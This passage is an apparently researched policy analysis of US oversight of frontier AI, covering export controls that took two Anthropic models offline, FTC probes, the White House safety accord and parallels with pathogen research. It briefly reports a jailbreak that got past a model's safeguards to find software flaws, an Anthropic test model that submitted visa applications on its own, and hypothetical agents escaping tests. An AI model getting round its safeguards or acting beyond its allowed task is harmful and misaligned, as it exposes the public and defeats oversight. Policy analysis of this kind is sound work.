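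The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, that started a 120-day period for its work, which would end on February 12, 2027. The leaders have divided some of the tasks. Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the White House accord, the voluntary safety pledge that AI companies signed in September. Michael is building a system through which companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. Kupor is consulting industries such as energy, manufacturing and finance.

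The task force also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) for a report on AI risk in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, in biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and in the control and accountability of models. PCAST is another advisory board, so its findings will not bind anyone.

Members of the administration disagree about how much oversight they want. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, have encouraged some oversight behind the scenes, including the voluntary model reviews. Sacks and Michael are wary of anything that could slow development or protect the leading companies from competition. Michael is building the incident reporting system but doubts the case for more regulation. These positions are compatible, since an official can want to know about accidents without wanting to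 license models. But the dispute within the administration could affect which incidents companies have to report and what happens after they do. Kupor denied that there was any "daylight" between Trump and the others on the need to win.

### What the force can order

The president can direct executive departments, so the task force can settle disputes among them if Trump supports its decisions. It could tell Commerce and the NSA which of them should test a model first, or have them share results. OSTP's pathogen policies have relied on the same kind of presidential power.

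Its influence over companies is less direct. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the leaders warned AI companies about "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They said they would not tolerate these failings but named no penalty. The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. According to a White House account of the first meeting, the members discussed no new laws or rules.

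Some task force members can act through their own agencies. For example, the FTC can investigate a company for deceiving its customers, and the Commerce Department controls exports. Statutes give the agencies these powers and set their limits. The task force can encourage an agency to use its existing powers but cannot give it new ones.

The task force set its first firm deadlines on December 3, after meeting six companies, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also set dates in January for control standards and reviews by their boards. These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but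 the promises are still unenforceable because the accord behind them is nonbinding (Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

### How the arrangement compares with GAO's standard

GAO asks whether an overseer can review the work, is open with the public, has enough expertise, is independent, and can enforce its decisions. No federal AI body meets all five tests, and the arrangement as a whole is weakest on openness and enforcement.

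The government's ability to review models has improved. CAISSI can test a model before its public release if the developer agrees, while the NSABB saw the bird flu papers only when they were ready to publish. But a test shortly before release comes too late to catch an accident during training, and a model that a company keeps for its own use may never get that test. The October guidance asks companies to report incidents from training and evaluation, so the reporting system that Michael is building could fill part of this gap if companies use it.

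Transparency has worsened since the summer. The AP compared CAISSI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. Some secrecy about AI tests makes sense, because a detailed report could show criminals which model is best at breaking into computers. But CAISSI could publish how many models it has tested, how often it found a serious problem and whether the developer fixed it. GAO made a similar recommendation to HHS about its reviews of risky pathogen research.

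The government's expertise is hard to judge from the outside because its specialists are spread across several agencies. The NSA has experts on cyberattacks, the Energy Department has experts on nuclear weapons, and CAISI has tested models from several companies. NIST has other AI testers too. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a separate program that NIST launched in July to grade models on data their developers have not seen. The weakness is at CAISI, which is supposed to bring much of this knowledge together. Its annual budget has not changed since 2024, even though it now has more companies to deal with and more kinds of risk to measure, and it has lost two directors this year.

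CAISI is more separate from AI developers than NIH is from pathogen researchers, because it neither builds nor funds commercial models. But its independence is limited, because it depends on the developers' cooperation and has to promote their interests abroad. A harsh public report on an American model could make it harder to get that cooperation and to promote those interests.

Critics told the AP that reporting to the White House could make this worse. They fear that officials will politicize decisions about risks ranging from cyberattacks to bioweapons, or soften findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to set policy for the public's benefit. The critics have no published example of the White House changing a finding, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice such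 a change if the center does not publish its results.

The task force's risk report raises the same concern. The American Institute of Physics reports that Sacks and Kratsios chair PCAST, the council that will write the report, and that its members seem more focused on technology development than earlier members were. Sacks also belongs to the group that ordered the report, and Kratsios, if The Information is right, supervises officials from the testing center. The FTC has a similar problem, since its chairman helps lead a task force that needs the companies' voluntary cooperation, while the agency may have to investigate them.

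The administration's case for central coordination starts from a real problem. With so many agencies involved, a company could receive conflicting requests, and a warning sent to one department might not reach another that needed it. The White House official quoted by The Information said that coordination with Commerce had already caused trouble. Supporters told the AP that closeness to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and perhaps more money. Curi expects Clayton to coordinate the group's work much as he does with the intelligence agencies. Kupor says that fixed rules could be out of date almost at once, and that the task force may recommend that different agencies regulate different parts of AI.

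These are good reasons for the White House to set priorities and make agencies share information, but not for it to supervise the people who judge test results. The White House could choose which risks CAISSI should test for first and leave the center to report what it finds, with a published rule that only security concerns can justify withholding a result.

Enforcement depends mostly on the companies. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance with the accord, according to the AP's November account. Kupor and other officials respond that outside audits and direct reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law. If an auditor tells a board about a danger and the company hides it from investors, the investors may be able to sue, so executives have a reason to take the audit seriously. But because securities law protects investors, it gives a company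 less reason to prevent harm to other people when that harm would barely affect its share price. It also doesn't give CAISSI or the task force the power to stop a release.

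## Which federal powers reach privately funded AI development

A university that breaks a funding condition can lose the federal money that supports its laboratories. Frontier developers get their money mainly from investors and customers, so the government can't stop them from training a model by refusing a grant. No act of Congress requires them to get approval before releasing one. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models that customers were already using, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

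Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls this a "de facto" licensing system for AI models, meaning that no law created it. Conner, who runs technology policy at the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, points out that the administration has not published its framework. Outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers, who has access to its terms, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. How close the arrangement comes to licensing depends on what the government could do to a company that refused.

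### Purchase contracts

The government's closest equivalent to a funding condition is a term in a purchase contract. An agency can choose which models to buy, restrict how its staff use them and require the seller to report security problems. It can also ask for changes in how a model behaves. In July 2025, for example, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

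But these terms apply only to what the company sells to the agency, whereas NIH's guidelines also cover a university's privately funded projects. A contract to supply a chatbot does not normally give the agency a say in how the developer trains its next model or what it sells to other customers. A company that dislikes the terms can also decline the sale.

The Pentagon used stronger leverage in early 2026. Al Habtoor Research Centre reports that Anthropic refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. This effectively barred defense contractors from using Anthropic's technology, so the company could lose their business as well as the Pentagon's. The dispute went to two federal courts. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein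 (2026) called the designation legally dubious.

The Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to relax its limits on military use, so the case offers little support for procurement as a safety tool. A buyer uses its leverage to get the product it wants, which may not be what the public needs. The designation also did not stop Anthropic's research. The company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, while the lawsuits were under way, and it released two more advanced models in June.

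### The June 2026 order

Mythos Preview's hacking ability prompted the administration to seek earlier access to such models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2, says a voluntary framework should let developers ask whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer could give the government pre-release access for up to 30 days and help it choose the trusted partners that get the model early.

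The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to those other partners, which may happen well before its public release. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed version also gave the commerce secretary a consulting role that the draft lacked.

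The framework covers models based only on their cyber capabilities, so a model that was very good at helping someone design a pathogen could fall outside it. The order also sets no penalty for a company that releases a model without offering access, and it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or approval requirement.

The president could not have created such a requirement alone. Just Security notes that the order invokes no statute that would support one, and argues that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt to impose it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* agrees that the order ruled out an "FDA for AI", but argues that a government test for when a model has become dangerous would give a future mandatory system a stronger basis than President Biden's 2023 order did.

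### Why Anthropic withdrew two models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On June 12, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to block access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees and people living in the United States. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

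The power came from the Export Administration Regulations, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security runs under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau can require a company to get a license for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that normally precedes a new regulation. Rozenshtein notes that the bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

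The two sides disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got around its safeguards, and used it to identify software flaws. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) said the company's response had damaged the government's trust.

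Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the letter had not specified the security concern and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. These results are better evidence than Sacks's description because they are specific enough for others to check. But they come from the company that wanted access to its product restored, and they cover only the flaws in Amazon's report.

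Pre-release testing had not prevented the dispute. Anthropic says that the US government, its British counterpart and outside groups helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. They found no universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, but Anthropic had warned that narrower ones were likely. Nobody had agreed in advance how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act. In late June, Anthropic proposed scoring each one on four points:

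- how much it adds to what people can do with existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone else could find it

On such a scale, Amazon's technique might have called for a quick repair instead of a worldwide shutdown. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government uses blunt tools because it has neither a standard way to evaluate these problems nor proportionate remedies.

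### Is using a model an export?

Commerce's legal case was weaker than Anthropic's quick compliance suggests. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined Commerce's letter after Bloomberg published it. In it, Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the rule to every foreign national and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce also cited a part of the 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

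It is harder to say what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. The weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the easiest part of its models to treat as controlled technology, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem and, in the long run, make it harder for American companies to hire foreign talent.

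Commerce might instead treat a model's dangerous answer as an export. The export regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for building a cyber weapon could meet that definition. This theory could justify blocking particular answers, but it fits the June 12 letter poorly, because the letter named the models themselves and did not identify the controlled items their answers would help someone build.

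The broadest theory is that letting a foreigner use the model is an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release if it does not reveal the technology, and a Fable user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer without seeing the weights or code. Commerce has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

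Supporters of the control could point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on its answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. In response to this argument, the Harvard Law Review essay compares models to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a finished program's source code, but the deemed-export rule does not cover the finished program. Since the possibility of a difficult reconstruction doesn't make sharing the program a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make using a model one.

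The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology. Rozenshtein suggests that the House would have had little need for the bill if existing law clearly covered such use. In May 2025, the Commerce Department had repealed the only rule that put model weights on its control list, a Biden-era regulation.

Open-weight models are harder for the government to regulate. The regulations exempt software that its developer has already made widely available, and *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Restrictions would then have to apply at other points. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions leave the federal government only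 a narrow path to regulating such models. The First Amendment may also limit regulation. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unsettled whether weights are speech, but recommends building speech protections into any licensing system anyway. The government therefore has the most power over developers that keep their models on their own servers and can still turn the models off.

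### How a company could fight an export control

A company that gets an "is informed" letter can apply for a license, negotiate or sue. Suing is difficult because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies in court. A challenger generally has to argue that Commerce exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution. The company also has to obey the letter during the lawsuit or risk severe penalties, and keeping its newest model offline for a few months can be very costly because the model may soon be out of date.

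Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers went to court. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that had built its platform on Fable, asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the directive and signaled that it would seek an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarizes the company's argument that the government had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other laws allow.

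Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which may have left the judge with little to decide. Similarly, the Dutch courts never settled whether scientists need an export license to publish, because Fouchier already had his. If Commerce imposes controls suddenly and lifts them within weeks, it may be able to reuse this doubtful power before any court rules on it.

### What Anthropic promised to get its models back

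On June 26, Commerce let a listed group of organizations use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which referred to Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. The department withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. The company also said that researchers from Commerce's testing center had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If the company described their view accurately, the decision to shut off the models is harder to understand.

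The agreement covered more than fixing the jailbreak. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for these two models and future ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Anthropic separately promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and provide computing power for their research.

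These promises cover much of what the June order had made voluntary, and Commerce could now enforce some of them by threatening to require a license again. This makes them similar to funding conditions, except that the company risks losing access to foreign customers and employees instead of grant money. But NIH publishes its conditions and applies them to every grantee, while Commerce negotiated these with one company.

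### The limited release of GPT-5.6

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on June 26, it said that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected restrictions as severe as government approval of each customer and a limit of about 20 partners at launch. OpenAI wrote that this process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them.

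The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote, attributes this to the Anthropic case. OpenAI had just seen Commerce force a competitor's models offline, so it had good reason to agree. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch in July, and Conner argues that this made government approval a regular part of releasing a frontier model.

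The evidence for that chain of events is mixed. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's withdrawal, so it might have accepted some limits anyway. Still, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the restricted launch as "bad news", and after June 12 no company could assume it was safe to refuse a request from Commerce.

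Conner's description fits the release of the most capable closed models reasonably well. But comparing the arrangement to licensing makes it look better than it is, because a licensing law would normally set a standard for applicants to meet, a time limit for the decision and a process for appeals. Conner worries that officials could use their influence over early access to help political allies, or delay one company's model while approving a competitor's. He has no example of either, but the secrecy would make favoritism hard to detect.

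Few participants reject all government power over releases. Conner wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure and court review. Days before the June 12 letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, along with protection against political favoritism. They object to Commerce's process, but improving it would still leave a legal gap, because neither case gave the government control over what a company trains or how its American staff use a model before release.

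### The Defense Production Act

In 2024 the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, surveyed the government's existing powers over frontier AI. It covered the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency powers, conditions on federal funding and the FTC's consumer protection powers. The government still has these powers but uses them differently. In 2024 it used the Defense Production Act to learn what developers were training, and in 2026 it used export controls to influence what they released.

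Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to secure supplies for national defense. It lets the president require companies to fill defense orders before other orders, and collect information needed to administer the act. President Biden used the power to collect information in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, models using more than a set amount of computation, initially 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The companies had to describe their training plans, their security measures for the model weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make a model do something dangerous.

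This is the only one of these powers that the government has directed at training itself. The duty applied regardless of who paid for a model or whether the company planned to sell it, but it only required companies to report. The act does not clearly authorize the government to stop an unsafe training run or to decide whether a finished model may be sold.

A company could argue in court that requiring routine safety reports goes beyond the Defense Production Act, a law about defense supplies. The government would answer that it can't plan for national defense without knowing what the most capable models can do. Trump revoked Biden's order requiring the reports on his first day back in office, before the courts settled the question. A president could issue a similar order again, but Congress has to renew most of the act periodically, so the act is an uncertain basis for permanent oversight.

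### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat restrict transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury uses it for most sanctions. Sanctions on Russia under IEEPA already cover some cloud services, and in that respect the act fits the use of an AI model better than export law does. The government could use it to stop an American developer from serving a sanctioned foreign company. Violators face civil and criminal penalties.

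The requirement for a foreign connection excludes most of a developer's internal work. If an American company trained a model with American money and staff and used it only in its own offices, there might be no foreign transaction to restrict. A foreign fund's investment could count as one, but using that investment as grounds to control the whole training run would stretch the law considerably.

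IEEPA also protects the exchange of "informational materials", such as publications and films. A developer could argue that a model's answers qualify, and Legion made a similar argument in its lawsuit. The Harvard Law Review essay describes IEEPA as an even weaker basis for the June directive than the export regulations. An existing emergency order on communications technology would not help the government much, because its purpose is to keep risky foreign technology out of the United States.

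### The FTC and criminal law

The FTC can act against businesses that treat consumers deceptively or unfairly. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Exaggerating the safety testing of an AI product could be deceptive, and releasing one with a dangerous flaw the company knew about could be unfair.

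The FTC is now using this power on frontier developers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had confirmed subpoenaing Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. People at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

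These demands can reach further into a company than the Commerce Department's voluntary tests, because the FTC can ask a court to enforce them. A company can first ask the commission to narrow or cancel a demand, then contest it in court. If the FTC later orders the company to change its practices, the company can appeal. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, but it can seek penalties if the company breaks a resulting order.

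The FTC can sometimes act after a model has been trained. In a 2021 settlement, it required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models developed with its users' pictures. But the agency has to connect a developer's conduct to consumers. It would have a strong case against a company that lied to customers about an accident. The connection would be much weaker if a model caused damage during a private experiment and the company had not misled customers about it.

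Criminal law covers some of the same incidents. The June order directed the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use AI agents to obtain data illegally. The main federal hacking statute generally requires intentional access without permission. Prosecutors could use it against a criminal who directs an agent to attack a hospital, but they would have more trouble if the agent had escaped from a developer's test and nobody had intended an attack.

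### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the six companies that the task force met in December. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the launch the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

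The accord could reach earlier stages than export controls do, because a company's internal controls can cover training and private use as well as products. Its first test will be whether the companies meet the deadlines they accepted in December. They are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. A company may therefore have to choose its auditor a month before it knows the standards the auditor will apply.

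The accord also needs rules for the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the unanswered question of who audits the auditors a giant loophole, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that honest auditors need protection from competitors who do careless work for less. Both writers work for auditing firms and could gain business from stricter requirements. Their concern is still reasonable, because the developer chooses and pays its auditor and so has an incentive to pick a firm that asks easy questions.

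The accord sets no penalty for a signatory that misses a deadline. The task force could criticize the company publicly, and agencies could consider its record when they buy AI products. Commerce could also look for grounds to impose an export control, although it would need a legal basis other than the broken promise. For Anthropic, it has already tied export controls to cooperation by making the return of Fable and Mythos depend on the company continuing to cooperate.

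The FTC might be able to act against a company that advertised compliance with the accord while secretly ignoring it. The company would have misled customers who chose its product because it claimed that an independent auditor had checked it. A company that openly withdrew would be harder to pursue, because it would no longer be deceiving anyone.

The table compares what each power can do at each stage. "Internal use" means use by the developer before or instead of a public release.

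| Power | Training | Internal use | Release | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase contracts | Only if the seller agrees | Only if the seller agrees | Can set terms for models the government buys | Can require reports about systems sold to the government |
| June 2026 order | Developer may ask whether its model is covered | No requirement | Up to 30 days of voluntary access before other partners get the model | No reporting requirement for developers |
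| Export controls | Can limit foreign employees' access to weights | Same limits on foreign employees; no clear reach over American staff | Can restrict transfers of weights abroad; power over remote use is disputed | Can impose a license requirement immediately |
| Defense Production Act | Can require reports if a president issues a new order | Can require reports | Can require test results; no clear power to block a release | Can require information related to national defense |
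| Emergency economic powers | Only where there is a foreign interest | Only where there is a foreign interest | Can block dealings with foreigners, except informational materials | Can sanction foreign attackers |
| FTC | Can act on deception or consumer harm, including by seeking deletion of a model | Weak unless consumers are misled or harmed | Can act against false safety claims and unfair products | Can demand documents and testimony |
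| Criminal law | Only if training involves a crime | Can punish intentional hacking | Can punish people who use a model for crimes | Can punish intentional hacking; accidental escapes are harder to prosecute |
| White House accord | Promised internal controls and audits | Promised internal controls and audits | Promised controls; no power to stop a release | No penalty for breaking a promise |

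## What the cases share, and where AI differs from pathogen research

The bird flu experiments, the EcoHealth grant and the Reedley warehouse involved very different science, but in each case the people doing the work knew about it well before anyone independent could judge it. The table compares the main pathogen cases with the AI case of June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline.

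| Case | What triggered action | Who knew first | Who could stop the work | What escaped oversight | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu papers, 2011–2012 | Two teams sent papers to journals | The teams and NIH, their funder | NIH, before it paid for the work | The experiments, which were over before the NSABB saw them | DURC policy; HHS reviews of H5N1 proposals |
| Federal laboratory accidents, 2014 | Live anthrax in the wrong laboratory; forgotten smallpox vials | CDC and FDA staff | CDC and FDA | A failed procedure and an unnoticed stock | Pause on flu and coronavirus funding, then the 2017 framework |
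| EcoHealth grant, 2016–2021 | A progress report on hybrid viruses | EcoHealth and the Wuhan laboratory | NIAID, through the grant's terms | A result that NIH says required an immediate report | Stricter terms for EcoHealth |
| Horsepox, 2017–2018 | A company's announcement | The Alberta team, its university and Tonix | The university | Any review of whether the vaccine justified the risk | 2026 ban on federal money for rebuilding extinct viruses, which leaves out private work |
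| Boston University, 2022 | A paper posted online and the news coverage | The scientists, their biosafety committee and the city | The university and the city; NIH's power was in dispute | Federal review before the experiments | Annual reports on such work under the 2026 policy |
| Reedley, 2022–2023 | A garden hose in a warehouse wall | The operators | City and county | The whole site | Bills in Congress; federal testing of samples from a related site |
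| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards | Amazon's researchers | Anthropic; Commerce, on doubtful legal grounds | Training, and use by American staff | Anthropic promised the government earlier access |

A federal agency had clear power to stop the work only where it paid for the research or ran the laboratory. In the other four cases, the power belonged to a university, a local government or the company itself, or it depended on an export rule that may not cover the use of AI models.

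Officials learned of a problem through routine reporting only once, when EcoHealth's annual report described its hybrid viruses. In the other cases, they learned from manuscripts, a press release, news coverage, a chance discovery or another company's researchers.

### The three pauses

Scientists or officials have paused some pathogen research three times since 2012.

| | 2012–2013 | 2014–2017 | 2025–2026 |
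|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposed it | Flu researchers | The White House | The president, by an executive order that funding agencies carried out |
| Whom it bound | Nobody by law; the signatories and the agencies that joined them | Applicants for new federal funding and existing contractors; others received only a request | Federally funded researchers, including NIH's own |
| Planned length | 60 days | About nine months | Until a new policy, due in 120 days |
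| Actual length | One year | Three years and two months | 19 months by early December 2026, and still in force |
| What was to end it | Time for an international discussion, then agreed safety conditions | A new funding policy | A new policy; now also agency instructions and a review body |
| What ended it | The researchers declared that it had served its purpose | HHS published a review procedure | Nothing yet |

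Each pause has lasted at least four times as long as planned, and none required a measured reduction in risk before it could end. Even the 2014 pause, which produced a serious study of the risks, could end regardless of what the study found. The U.S. Government policy sets only administrative conditions for ending the current suspension.

It would have been hard to show that the risk had fallen. The Congressional Research Service reports that the rules for reporting laboratory accidents vary and that no single repository collects the reports. Even the number of projects that stopped in 2014 is uncertain. NIH sent 18 letters, while GAO's 2023 audit of the framework, *HHS Could Improve Oversight of Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, puts the number of projects at 21. The Congressional Research Service started from 36 projects and could not establish which had stopped.

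Serious accidents are also too rare to serve as a measure. GAO reviewed scientific articles and biosecurity reports and interviewed eight experts for *HHS Should Publicly Share More Information on How Risk Is Assessed* (2026). Neither the written sources nor seven of the experts identified an illness or outbreak that had definitively resulted from research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The eighth expert believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Officials could instead have tracked near misses or how often reviewers wrongly cleared a proposal, but no pause had a target for either.

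The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted less than three weeks and came closer to ending because of a test result. Anthropic had tested its new filter against the reported jailbreak, but Commerce does not appear to have published a score the filter had to reach.

### Division among agencies and other causes of failure

If Congress had merged all the federal offices that oversaw pathogen research into one agency in 2011, without changing the rules or legal powers, some of the failures would probably not have happened. An agency responsible for all dangerous pathogens would have found it harder to leave the Reedley vials to someone else. It might have collected accident reports in one place and assessed the country's high-containment laboratories as a group, as GAO has recommended since 2009. In 2025, scientists would not have faced several agencies that reportedly disagreed about what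 the president's order meant.

Dividing oversight among agencies also created overlap. GAO found that department-level review, the DURC policies and the Select Agent Program all applied to the two bird flu projects HHS approved in 2018. Boston University's coronavirus experiments may not have fallen under any of them. But this uneven coverage came from the scope of the rules, so a single agency applying the same rules would have had the same problem.

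The merger would not have fixed most of the other failures. The vague phrase "reasonably anticipated" came from the department's own framework, and in practice one institute, NIAID, applied it. GAO found that the framework fell short on two of GAO's five elements of effective oversight, the ability to perform reviews and transparency. Neither shortcoming came from a dispute between departments.

A merger could have worsened the conflict of interest at NIAID, which decided which of its own projects HHS would review. GAO did not list a lack of independence among the framework's shortcomings, but the NIAID committee that decided on referrals was independent only of the individual program officer, not of the institute. The Congressional Research Service saw a similar problem in the 2024 policy, under which HHS would have reviewed proposals that its own panels had recommended for funding. Both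 arrangements needed more separation between funders and reviewers.

Merging the agencies would not have given them new legal powers either. The new agency could not have used the Select Agent Program's powers against a private company that held only unlisted pathogens, however many inspectors it had. The 60-day limit on emergency exemptions, which made CDC reluctant to list SARS-CoV-2, is also set by law, so only Congress could have changed it.

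These other causes let more research escape review than division among agencies did. Division was a main cause only in Reedley, where CDC's limited legal authority also mattered. The bird flu papers reached the board late because no rule required anyone to consult it earlier. NIAID handled the EcoHealth grant under a narrow definition and did not follow up on a missing report. The horsepox and Boston University experiments showed the limits of rules tied to federal money, though the horsepox work was also done outside the country.

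This judgment covers only cases that became public, so it would miss coordination failures that nobody noticed. GAO's sources could not definitively trace any outbreak to this research, so nobody can rank the causes by how much they harmed people.

Supporters of a single agency could reply that division contributed to the other problems. Without an agency responsible for the whole field, nobody has the job of asking Congress to close a gap in the law. This is a reasonable point, since White House officials could not say how much of the riskiest research was private. But clear responsibility did not lead HHS to fix its own definition. CDC was clearly responsible for the list of human pathogens, yet it did not seek longer emergency exemptions until June 2023, more than three years after the pandemic began.

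### How AI development differs

AI oversight already has versions of the most damaging problems in pathogen research. No federal statute requires a developer to get approval for a frontier model, the government had no agreed standard for judging the Fable jailbreak, and under the White House accord each company chooses its own auditor. But AI development differs from pathogen research in ways that affect how far the lessons apply.

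The government has far fewer places to watch in frontier AI than in pathogen research. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that international oversight can focus on five to ten of the world's largest companies. Training a frontier model requires huge, visible and expensive infrastructure and advanced chips from a concentrated supply chain. By comparison, the Select Agent Program oversees 226 institutions and may never learn of a laboratory that fails to register.

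The Reedley case is a weak guide to frontier AI because the main AI developers are easy to find. The lesson about legal authority applies more strongly, because a law covering a few companies could reach much of the risk. But a regulator that oversees so few companies may depend heavily on each one's cooperation, as CAISI already does.

An AI developer's safety judgments need an outside check even more than NIAID's did, because the developer has a commercial stake in them. NIAID wanted to fund good science, but its income did not depend on the experiments it approved. A developer that decides its newest model is unsafe may lose a major source of revenue.

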